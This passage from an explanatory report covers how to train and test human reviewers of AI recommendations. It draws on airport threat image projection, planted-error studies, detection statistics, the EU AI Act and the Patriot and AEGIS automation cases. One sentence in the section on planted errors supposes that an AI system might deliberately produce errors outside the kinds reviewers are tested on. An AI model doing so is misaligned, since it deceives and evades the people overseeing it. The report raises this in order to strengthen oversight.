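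Whether planting improved the students' sensitivity is less certain. False alarms were too rare for Becker and colleagues to calculate d′, but they infer from the steady false alarm rate that students became better at finding targets. A lower criterion, however, could have raised the hit rate from 68% to 76% while raising a 1% false alarm rate only to about 1.8%. That increase is roughly one extra false alarm per student, which would be easy to miss. The eye tracking is stronger evidence of a real improvement, because students looked at more of the targets.

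### When planting adds false alarms

In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists usually read each breast-screening mammogram, and a third settles disagreements. The second reader can catch what the first missed, but is expensive. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted tumours could replace the second reader. With only one initial reader per mammogram, each radiologist would have half as many to read and could spend the time saved on images with planted tumours, known as catch trials.

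Most of the participants were students. Fourteen searched the images in pairs, 13 of them also searched alone with catch trials (planted images), and another 20 people checked the suspected targets. Only 4% of the real images contained a target, but adding about seven planted images for every ten real ones raised the overall share to 44%. The participants knew about the catch trials, because professional radiologists would have to know about them too.

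In the first experiment, people searched for a faint T on a noisy background. Catch trials probably raised both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, with only weak evidence that they improved discrimination (d′). Both systems required the same number of readings, but people took 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear with catch trials, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading.

The second experiment used blurred discs as malignant tumours and sharp-edged discs as benign ones. The hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ stayed roughly the same. Chen and Howe concluded that the method wasn't worth testing in a clinic.

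Despite this result, one reader with catch trials probably found more targets than two without them. But the improvement came mostly from readers being more willing to report a tumour, and in breast screening a false alarm rate of 20% would send far too many healthy women for further tests.

Chen and Howe review three earlier studies that inserted short bursts of frequent targets into a search for rare ones. In all three, people became readier to report a target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) improved in the studies of airport screeners and of laboratory staff looking for cervical cancer, but not in a laboratory study with X-rays of luggage. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts can restore this ability only where rarity had reduced it. The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen items, which is a reason to scatter planted errors throughout the work.

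Gelernter (2013), in *Effective threat detection for surveillance*, tested whether people notice rare events more often when the events are repeated. A Carnegie Mellon University press release, *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013), reports that 108 people watched security video for two hours after half an hour of training. They spent most of that time counting and classifying hats, but also had to click when they saw a threat, such as someone brandishing a knife. People who were shown two threats missed about 45% of them, while those who were shown 25 missed about 25%.

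The 25 threats served as both the treatment and the test, so the experiment did not separate planted threats from real ones. It shows that people notice frequent events more often, but not that planted events help them notice other kinds of events. The group with two threats had only 72 chances in total to detect one. The press release also gives no false alarm rates, so part of the improvement could come from people clicking more readily.

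The results probably differ because people made different kinds of mistake. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, and in the eye-tracking experiment more than half of the misses without planting happened because the student never looked at the target. Guiding their eyes could fix that without adding false alarms. A blurred disc is hard to judge even when someone looks straight at it, so expecting more tumours mostly made people call more discs tumours. In the surveillance experiment, people were busy with a task involving hats, and frequent threats may have reminded them to watch for threats as well.

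The comparisons also differed. Becker and colleagues compared the same people with and without planted errors, whereas Chen and Howe compared planted errors with a second reader. No experiment varied these features one at a time, so the explanation remains untested. If the explanation is right, planting errors should help a doctor who overlooks the allergy on page 14 more than a radiologist who sees a faint line and can't decide whether it is a bleed.

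### How many planted errors it takes to measure a reviewer

A hit rate based on a few planted errors is mostly noise. If each planted error is an independent test of roughly the same difficulty, the number needed for a given margin of error is:

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / m²

Here h is the reviewer's true hit rate, m is the margin of error either way, and 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval. For a hit rate of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62.

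| Planted errors | Margin either way at a true hit rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points |
| 62 | 10 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 246 | 5 points |

Comparing two reviewers takes more planted errors. If two equally good reviewers each get 62, their measured hit rates can easily differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, planting 62 errors also requires more than 2,100 items, which would take a reviewer who handles 40 recommendations a day over ten weeks.

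Buser examined how reliably planted images distinguish between screeners, using four years of data on 728 screeners and 1.2 million planted images. She repeatedly split each screener's images into two random halves and correlated the hit rates from the two halves. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured hit rates that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to divide screeners roughly into stronger and weaker groups. Decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8.

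Buser recommends at least 100 planted images per screener, which gives a reliability of about 0.7 if the images are difficult enough. The number needed for 0.7 rose from 92 in the first half-year to 205 in the last. Reaching 0.8 took 158 images in the first half-year and 351 in the last, when about 85% of screeners saw fewer than that.

The measure seems to have become less reliable because screeners did better. As the average hit rate rose, more of them came close to the maximum, which left smaller differences between them to detect. Buser thinks they had probably become familiar with the pictures. She recommends a large library of pictures, with perhaps a tenth replaced each year. Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier found reliabilities of 0.58 or lower for cabin baggage, and they also suspected that high hit rates were the cause.

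An organisation can use the margin of error to judge whether its reviewers are good enough, but reliability matters when it wants to rank them. If every reviewer caught exactly 80% of errors, planting a thousand errors for each would measure that rate very precisely, yet reliability would be zero because the reviewers would not differ.

### Whether the score predicts performance on real threats

Covert tests provide a more realistic comparison. Airport staff try to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint, and the airport records whether the screener finds it. Buser compared 1,194 such tests with the same screeners' results on planted images. Screeners passed 79.5% of the covert tests. Those with a hit rate on planted images one standard deviation above average had 48% higher odds of passing, which would mean a pass rate of about 85%, compared with about 80% for an average screener.

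This is the first evidence that scores on planted images are related to performance at the checkpoint, but the relationship is modest. Buser also used planted images from both before and after each covert test, so she didn't strictly predict later performance from earlier scores. The analysis included an average of only 2.5 covert tests per screener, far too few to judge anyone individually. Planted images can supply enough tests to score each screener, and covert tests can show whether those scores overstate screeners' performance.

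The scores were higher than the covert-test results. One likely reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a representative sample of planted images for visible flaws and implausible scenarios. Buser reports that about a third of them looked unrealistic.

Suppose screeners recognise a third of planted images by flaws that give them away, and always catch those, but catch only 70% of the rest. Their measured hit rate would be 80%, which overstates how well they do when they can't tell that an image is planted. Planting more images would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias.

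### What planted errors can and cannot estimate

If planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, an organization can use them to estimate how many real errors its reviewers missed. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors and 16 real ones has probably faced about 20 real ones and missed 4. But if the planted errors are too easy and the reviewer catches only 60% of real ones, the same 16 catches imply about 27 real errors and 11 misses.

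Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use planted errors to address a different question, whether people could still catch a particular kind of error if the automated checker they rely on stopped working. The paper is theoretical and its figures come from a simulated organisation, but it sets out how to measure this ability with standard detection tests.

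Suppose reviewers use a second program that flags doubtful AI recommendations. At a false alarm rate of 5%, they catch 50% of planted errors without the program and 91% with it, so the program raises their d′ from 1.64 to 2.99. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up. The squares here are 2.71 and 8.96, so the program contributes the difference, 6.25.

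The organisation can then score the program alone on the same cases. If the square of its own d′ is 9, the reviewers gained less from it than they could have. They may have been deferring to its mistakes, or its evidence may have overlapped with theirs. If the program gives only a yes-or-no flag, that could also explain part of the gap. Repeating the program's test on new cases shows whether its performance has declined.

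Repeated tests without the program could also show whether reviewers are losing their skill. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in effort or the patients might explain some of the drop.

These tests have to be large. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan calculate a standard error of about 0.25 for d′, or a margin of about 0.5 either way. That margin is larger than the improvement from 2.49 to 2.93 in the first training example. Testing 400 clean cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few false alarms to count.

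Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Gan and Gan make this point about research produced by AI, where an organisation might plant a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test in a verified analysis. A reviewer who catches all of these could still miss a flaw that nobody anticipated. The reviewer could also miss errors that an AI system deliberately chose because they fell outside the tested kinds.

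### Planting errors among AI recommendations

The procedure for practice cases provides realistic errors taken from the system's own failures. To plant them in live work, the organisation also has to choose between adding an old case to the queue and changing the recommendation on a current one.

An old case is safer because no current decision depends on it. But a doctor may notice that the patient isn't on the ward, so old cases work best where reviewers don't know the people involved. Changing a current recommendation is closer to projecting a gun onto the X-ray of a real bag, but the wrong recommendation could then take effect with one click. For urgent work such as emergency head scans, the organisation should use only old cases and keep them clearly separate from the queue of waiting patients.

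A planted recommendation must go no further than the reviewer, whether they accept or reject it. For example, if a doctor accepts a summary with a planted omission, the software should stop it before it enters the admission notes, show the doctor what was missing, and present the original summary for a fresh decision. If the doctor rejects it, the software must immediately show that the omission was planted, before the doctor phones the ward about an allergy that the original summary recorded correctly. If the software fails to remove the planted summary, it should hold the case. Planted cases must also stay out of error statistics and any data used to retrain the AI.

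Before a planted error is used, at least two experts should independently agree that the recommendation is wrong and that the reviewer has enough information to see it. They should also check the rest of the case for unintended mistakes. Otherwise a reviewer may reject the recommendation because of one of those, and the software will record that they found the planted error. A planted error that a competent reviewer could reasonably accept is worse than none, because the feedback teaches reviewers to reject good recommendations.

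The planted errors should cover every kind of error that matters, because Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a target they never planted. But estimating one reviewer's hit rate to within 10 percentage points for each of five kinds would take 310 planted errors, or almost 10,700 items at the airport's rate. It is more practical to estimate the hit rate for each kind of error across all reviewers, and for each reviewer across all kinds.

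Hit rates should also be read alongside false alarm rates. Many airport systems can't supply these, because they add fake threats to images of passengers' bags whose real contents are unknown. Buser describes a newer technique that inserts complete images of prepared bags, some of them harmless, so the airport knows the right answer for each one. The equivalent in AI review is to add old cases whose recommendations experts have confirmed as correct. The organisation can also follow up recommendations that reviewers reject in ordinary work to check whether they were correct.

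### Recognisable plants, lost time and trust

Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors by telltale signs, such as an unusual date format or the same allergy always being omitted. The hit rate on planted errors then rises while real errors get through as before, and reviewers may relax when the signs are absent. One check is to mix planted errors with the system's real ones and ask people outside the scheme which are which. If they do much better than guessing, the planted errors need to be more realistic. Another check is to compare hit rates on new and old planted errors. A much higher rate on the old ones suggests that reviewers remember them.

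Planting errors at airport rates adds little review time. If a review takes two minutes, 30 planted errors per 1,000 recommendations add an hour, plus the time for feedback and any second look. The rate in Chen and Howe's experiment would require more than 700 planted errors per 1,000 recommendations, adding almost 24 hours. An organisation could use those hours for a second reviewer instead.

Planting errors can also make reviewers think the AI is worse than it is. Someone who sees 30 planted errors and 20 real ones in 1,000 recommendations may conclude that the system is wrong 5% of the time, rather than about 2%, and start rejecting more of its correct recommendations. Feedback that identifies each plant lets reviewers tell planted errors from real ones, though it may also make errors seem less common. None of these experiments measured that trade-off with AI recommendations.

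Reviewers should know that the organisation plants errors, even if they don't know when. The screeners in Buser's airport study knew that the software was running and recording their results. Secret tests might better reflect how reviewers normally work at first, but reviewers would eventually find out and might then see the scheme as a trap.

Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which is hard to justify when the margin of error is 10 points or more. A reviewer who fears a penalty also has a reason to reject anything doubtful. It is fairer to respond to a low score with more testing and practice, and to take stronger action only if new cases confirm the problem.

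A reviewer may also assume that a genuine error is a test and not pursue it. Airport screeners press the same button for every suspected threat, and only then learn whether it was planted. Reviewers of AI recommendations need the same rule, so that they reject every suspected error without having to guess whether it was planted.

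## What a training programme should contain and how to test it

None of the experiments described so far tested a complete training programme for people who review AI recommendations, so an organisation has to put one together from parts, some better supported than others. The table lists these parts in the order a new reviewer would meet them. "Experiment" means researchers tested something close to that part with real or simulated automated advice, "analogy" means the finding comes from other inspection work, and "expert opinion" means specialists recommend it without a test.

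| Part | What the reviewer should be able to do afterwards | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The task without AI | Judge cases alone, to a set standard | Analogy (X-ray training) |
| 2. The system's known failures | Say in which kinds of case it tends to err | Experiment, but on warnings and reliability ratings, with mixed results |
| 3. A checking routine | Form a view and look for evidence against the AI's answer | Experiment, with mixed results |
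| 4. Practice on wrong outputs | Catch errors without rejecting many more correct outputs | Experiment, with a simpler aid than today's AI |
| 5. Authority and means to reject | Stop a recommendation without needing permission | Expert opinion, plus one experiment on the effort of rejecting |
| 6. Supervised live work | Keep to the routine at working pace | Expert opinion |
| 7. Refreshers | Stay at the standard after months and software updates | Expert opinion |

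### From the first test to live work

A reviewer who misreads head scans unaided has nothing to check the software against, so the programme should start with a test on cases with known answers and no AI. The test should measure how many bleeds the person finds and how many clear scans they wrongly call abnormal. It should also match the work they will do. In their August 2026 position paper on people who supervise AI agents, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language. A radiologist who is good at adult scans should therefore pass a separate test before reviewing the software's output on children's scans.

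The list of known failures should be short and give the software's version number. To check that reviewers have learned it, the instructor can describe ten cases and ask where the software is most likely to be wrong. The list then determines which scans reviewers record their own judgement on before seeing the software's, and which kinds of error they practise on. To pass, reviewers should meet a standard for both their hit rate and their false alarm rate.

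It is easy to promise reviewers authority and then undermine it. Gaube and colleagues argue that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. They warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers shouldn't benefit from approving an output, and that productivity targets shouldn't penalise careful checking. The reviewer in the first worked example rejects 65 of 1,000 recommendations. At ten minutes per rejection, that takes almost 11 hours, which would count as lost time under a target for reports per day.

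A hospital can run a drill to test whether reviewers have a working way to reject AI advice. A trainee on a night shift rejects a planted recommendation, and the organisers track whether the case stops, who picks it up, and how long that takes.

During a trainee's first weeks of live work, an experienced colleague should read the same cases independently and compare results. The colleague can see whether the trainee still opens the whole scan when the queue is long, and whether they act on their doubts or just note them. This period will contain too few errors to establish the trainee's hit rate. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, 200 cases contain about four errors, and a trainee who catches all four could still have a true hit rate as low as 40%.

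Reviewers should get refresher training after software updates as well as at regular intervals, because an update can change where the system errs. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023. Tesla sent out software with new alerts to keep drivers engaged while the car steered itself. It gave drivers no training, only a written summary that they could easily skip.

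Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and using a miss as another trigger for a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss might justify a break, which takes little time, but retraining should wait for a larger sample.

### Two missile systems and the rules around them

How well training works also depends on what the organisation does with people after the course. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can track aircraft and missiles, classify them as friendly, unknown or hostile, and fire without human input if the operators choose that mode. The two services used this similar automation very differently. Neither system is a modern AI recommender, so the comparison applies to AI review by analogy.

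Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the training involved too many rote drills and too little practice in exercising judgement. Crews also knew of Patriot's reputation for success in the Gulf War a decade earlier. In 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq that killed three people. In some of these incidents, the system misidentified a target while it wasn't in automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement, which is a commission error.

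The Navy gave people more of the work. Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do it by hand even when AEGIS is running automatically. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of an attack.

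The Patriot operators accepted wrong information and the Vincennes crew failed to use correct information, so a course that taught only distrust would have addressed only the Patriot disaster. Distrust also doesn't always make people cautious. A 1991 Navy manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, then tells sailors that if time is short and they get no correct reply, they must assume the contact is an enemy.

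This comparison is weak evidence. It rests on a handful of incidents, the services had different missions, and the manual appeared three years after the Vincennes disaster, so we can't use it to infer what that crew had learned. But it is plausible that teaching judgement has little effect if the default mode, the drills and the staffing all push people to accept the system's recommendations. A hospital would have the same problem if it taught radiologists to be sceptical, then set the software to file every reading that nobody rejected within two minutes.

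### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Three of its articles are relevant to training reviewers, and their requirements differ.

Article 4 covers AI systems in general, including those that are not high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law of July 2026, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". These measures must take account of people's knowledge, experience and training, and of where they will use the system. Under the new text, organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies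 in particular.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand and interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse a result. But the Act doesn't require a course on automation bias or evidence that reviewers resist it.

Article 26 comes closest to requiring training. Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

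The July amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists medical devices among these products, so head-scan software would normally fall under the later date. Where sector law already gives equal protection, the amendment also lets the European Commission limit some duties for such products, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26.

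None of these articles sets training hours, a syllabus, a minimum hit rate, a limit on false alarms or a retesting date. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reads Article 4 as a matter of documenting training and awareness programmes rather than certifying anyone's competence. For high-risk systems, "necessary" competence must mean more than attending training, but the Act doesn't specify how an organisation would prove it.

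Airport security has much more specific rules. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998, as adopted in 2015, required people who operate X-ray equipment to pass a standardised image interpretation test. They then had to do at least six hours of image recognition training and testing every six months, using a library of at least 1,000 images of 250 different threat articles. Threat image projection could replace those hours if its library had at least 6,000 images and the screener spent a third of their working time on the equipment. The rule covers people who search X-rays themselves, so its numbers don't transfer to AI review. But a hospital could likewise require an entry test, a minimum amount of practice and a minimum variety of cases.

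### Loss of skill and regular work without AI

A reviewer who passes the entry test may fall below that standard if they always work with AI. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. Four centres in Poland introduced software that marks possible polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before and after its introduction.

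Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Because the study was observational, something else that changed at the centres, such as the workload, could have caused some or all of the fall. If the software did cause it, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively when there were none, rather than lost any skill. They had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and an ability built up over that many seems unlikely to fade in three months. Doctors who had lost skill would need practice, but regular reminders of what it is like to search without the software may be enough to correct a changed habit.

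People in aviation have worried about the same problem for longer. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the plane, which crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report concerns after the crash that automation had made pilots too dependent on it and given them too little practice in difficult conditions. The crew also faced many confusing warnings, so lost skill alone can't explain the crash.

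Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is general and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Much of their support comes from studies of people who use AI to do their work rather than oversee it. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, engineering students diagnosed faults as well as before when their aid was switched off, though they had used it only for hours. Still, regular work without AI takes few enough resources that weaker evidence can justify it.

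The paper's proposals for training include regular exercises without AI and lessons on which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to notice when one's own attention is flagging. For scheduling, it proposes compulsory breaks, shifts that divide long or high-stakes tasks among several people, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The paper draws these proposals from earlier research and doesn't test them.

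Noticing one's own lapses is probably the weakest item, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were often highly confident in work where they had missed defects. Mitchell and colleagues note that breaks and rotation, by contrast, don't depend on a tired person's judgement. They also suggest tracking whether people review faster while approving just as often. This needs care, because breast-screening readers speed up over a session without a clear fall in the cancers they detect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge performance.

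No experiment shows how much unaided work is enough. Suppose a radiologist who reads 40 head scans a day reads four of them without seeing the software's marks. If the software normally saves a minute per scan, this adds four minutes to the day. Over a year the radiologist reads about 1,000 scans this way. If a tenth show a bleed, that is about 100 bleeds, enough to estimate an unaided detection rate of 80% to within 8 percentage points, provided someone later establishes which scans showed a bleed.

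Patients can keep the software's protection if it shows its answer after the radiologist has read the case. But a radiologist who expects to see that answer may search less carefully, so it is also useful to run some tests on old cases without the software.

### Designing the test

Organisations often assume that trained people will respond as the training intended. Boeing made a similar assumption about how pilots would respond to a flight-control feature on its 737 MAX. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite a US National Transportation Safety Board review of three flights in which the feature activated unintentionally. The pilots' responses differed from one another and from those Boeing had assumed in its hazard assessment.

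Suppose a group of hospitals has 100 reviewers and randomly assigns 50 to the programme and 50 to the usual introduction to the software. Without random assignment, the keenest reviewers would volunteer first. The untrained group is needed for comparison because everyone gains experience over the same weeks, partly from the system's real failures. If trained and untrained reviewers share an office and talk about the course, assigning whole departments is better, though it takes more reviewers.

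A third group could receive only a written instruction to reject AI recommendations more readily. If the course does no better than the instruction, the hospitals need not pay for the course.

The test's error rate should be close to that of normal work. As with practice cases, a separate test with 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations would take each reviewer more than 33 hours. Planting 20 errors among 1,000 live recommendations, with the safeguards described earlier, adds only about 40 minutes to each reviewer's work. If 2% of the live recommendations are already wrong, the planted errors raise the rate to about 4%, which is still much closer to normal than the rate in the experiments where at least one recommendation in six was wrong. At 40 recommendations a day, the test lasts five weeks.

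Ten of the planted errors should be kinds the programme covered, and ten should be kinds it didn't. The hospitals should report results for the two groups separately, because practice on one kind of failure may not help with another. An error should count as caught only if the reviewer stopped or corrected the recommendation. The experts who decide whether each rejection was justified shouldn't know which reviewers had the training.

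The analysis should treat each reviewer as one unit, because one person's decisions resemble each other. Suppose training raises the average hit rate from 60% to 75%, and reviewers' true hit rates within a group typically differ from the average by about 10 points. With 50 reviewers per group and 20 planted errors per reviewer, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 6 points either way. With 10 reviewers per group it is about 13 points, almost as large as the effect, so a single department will usually be too small to test its own programme.

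### When a higher hit rate is no improvement

Suppose the test produces that rise in the hit rate, from 60% to 75%, but false alarms also rise, from 5% to 15%. For the untrained reviewers, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(5%) is −1.645, so d′ is 0.253 + 1.645, or about 1.90. For the trained reviewers, z(75%) is 0.674 and z(15%) is −1.036, so d′ is about 1.71. The table applies these rates to 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. The last row gives the formula's predictions for untrained reviewers who simply reject more readily, raising their false alarm rate to 15%.

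| Reviewers | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct ones rejected (of 980) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 49 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| Trained | 15 | 147 | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Untrained, but readier to reject | 16 | 147 | 1.90 | 0.09 |

After the programme, reviewers catch three more errors but raise 98 more false alarms, or about 33 for each extra error. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, that is more than 16 hours of extra work. By this calculation, reviewers who were simply told to be stricter would have caught slightly more errors with the same number of false alarms. If the trained reviewers had caught 75% of the errors with false alarms still at 5%, their d′ would have been 2.32, and the programme would have been a clear success.

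The fall of 0.19 in d′ does not establish that the training made people worse at the task. The fall is small, and even 50 reviewers in each group might be too few to distinguish it from no change. If the two bell curves differ in width, d′ can also move when only the criterion has changed. But a real fall is possible if the course taught reviewers to rely on misleading cues. The hospitals could check for this by seeing which correct recommendations the trained reviewers rejected most often.

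Even if a missed error does enough harm to justify the extra false alarms, the plain instruction would be the better buy.

The results should also include time per case. If trained reviewers take two and a half minutes per case instead of two, 1,000 recommendations take over eight hours longer. Some of any improvement may then come from the extra time rather than the training, which the hospitals can check by giving some untrained reviewers the same time per case. They can also ask whether a second reviewer would catch more errors by spending those eight hours on the riskiest cases.

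The test should be repeated with new planted errors after three months and again after six or more, and the comparison group has to wait for its training until the final test is done. Hospitals that want to compare the two periods also need to plan how long they keep logs, because the AI Act only requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for six months. The pattern of any decline indicates what a refresher should contain. If hits and false alarms have both fallen but d′ has not, reviewers can still recognise errors but have stopped expecting them, and more frequent planted errors may be enough. If d′ has fallen, they need to practise on wrong outputs again.
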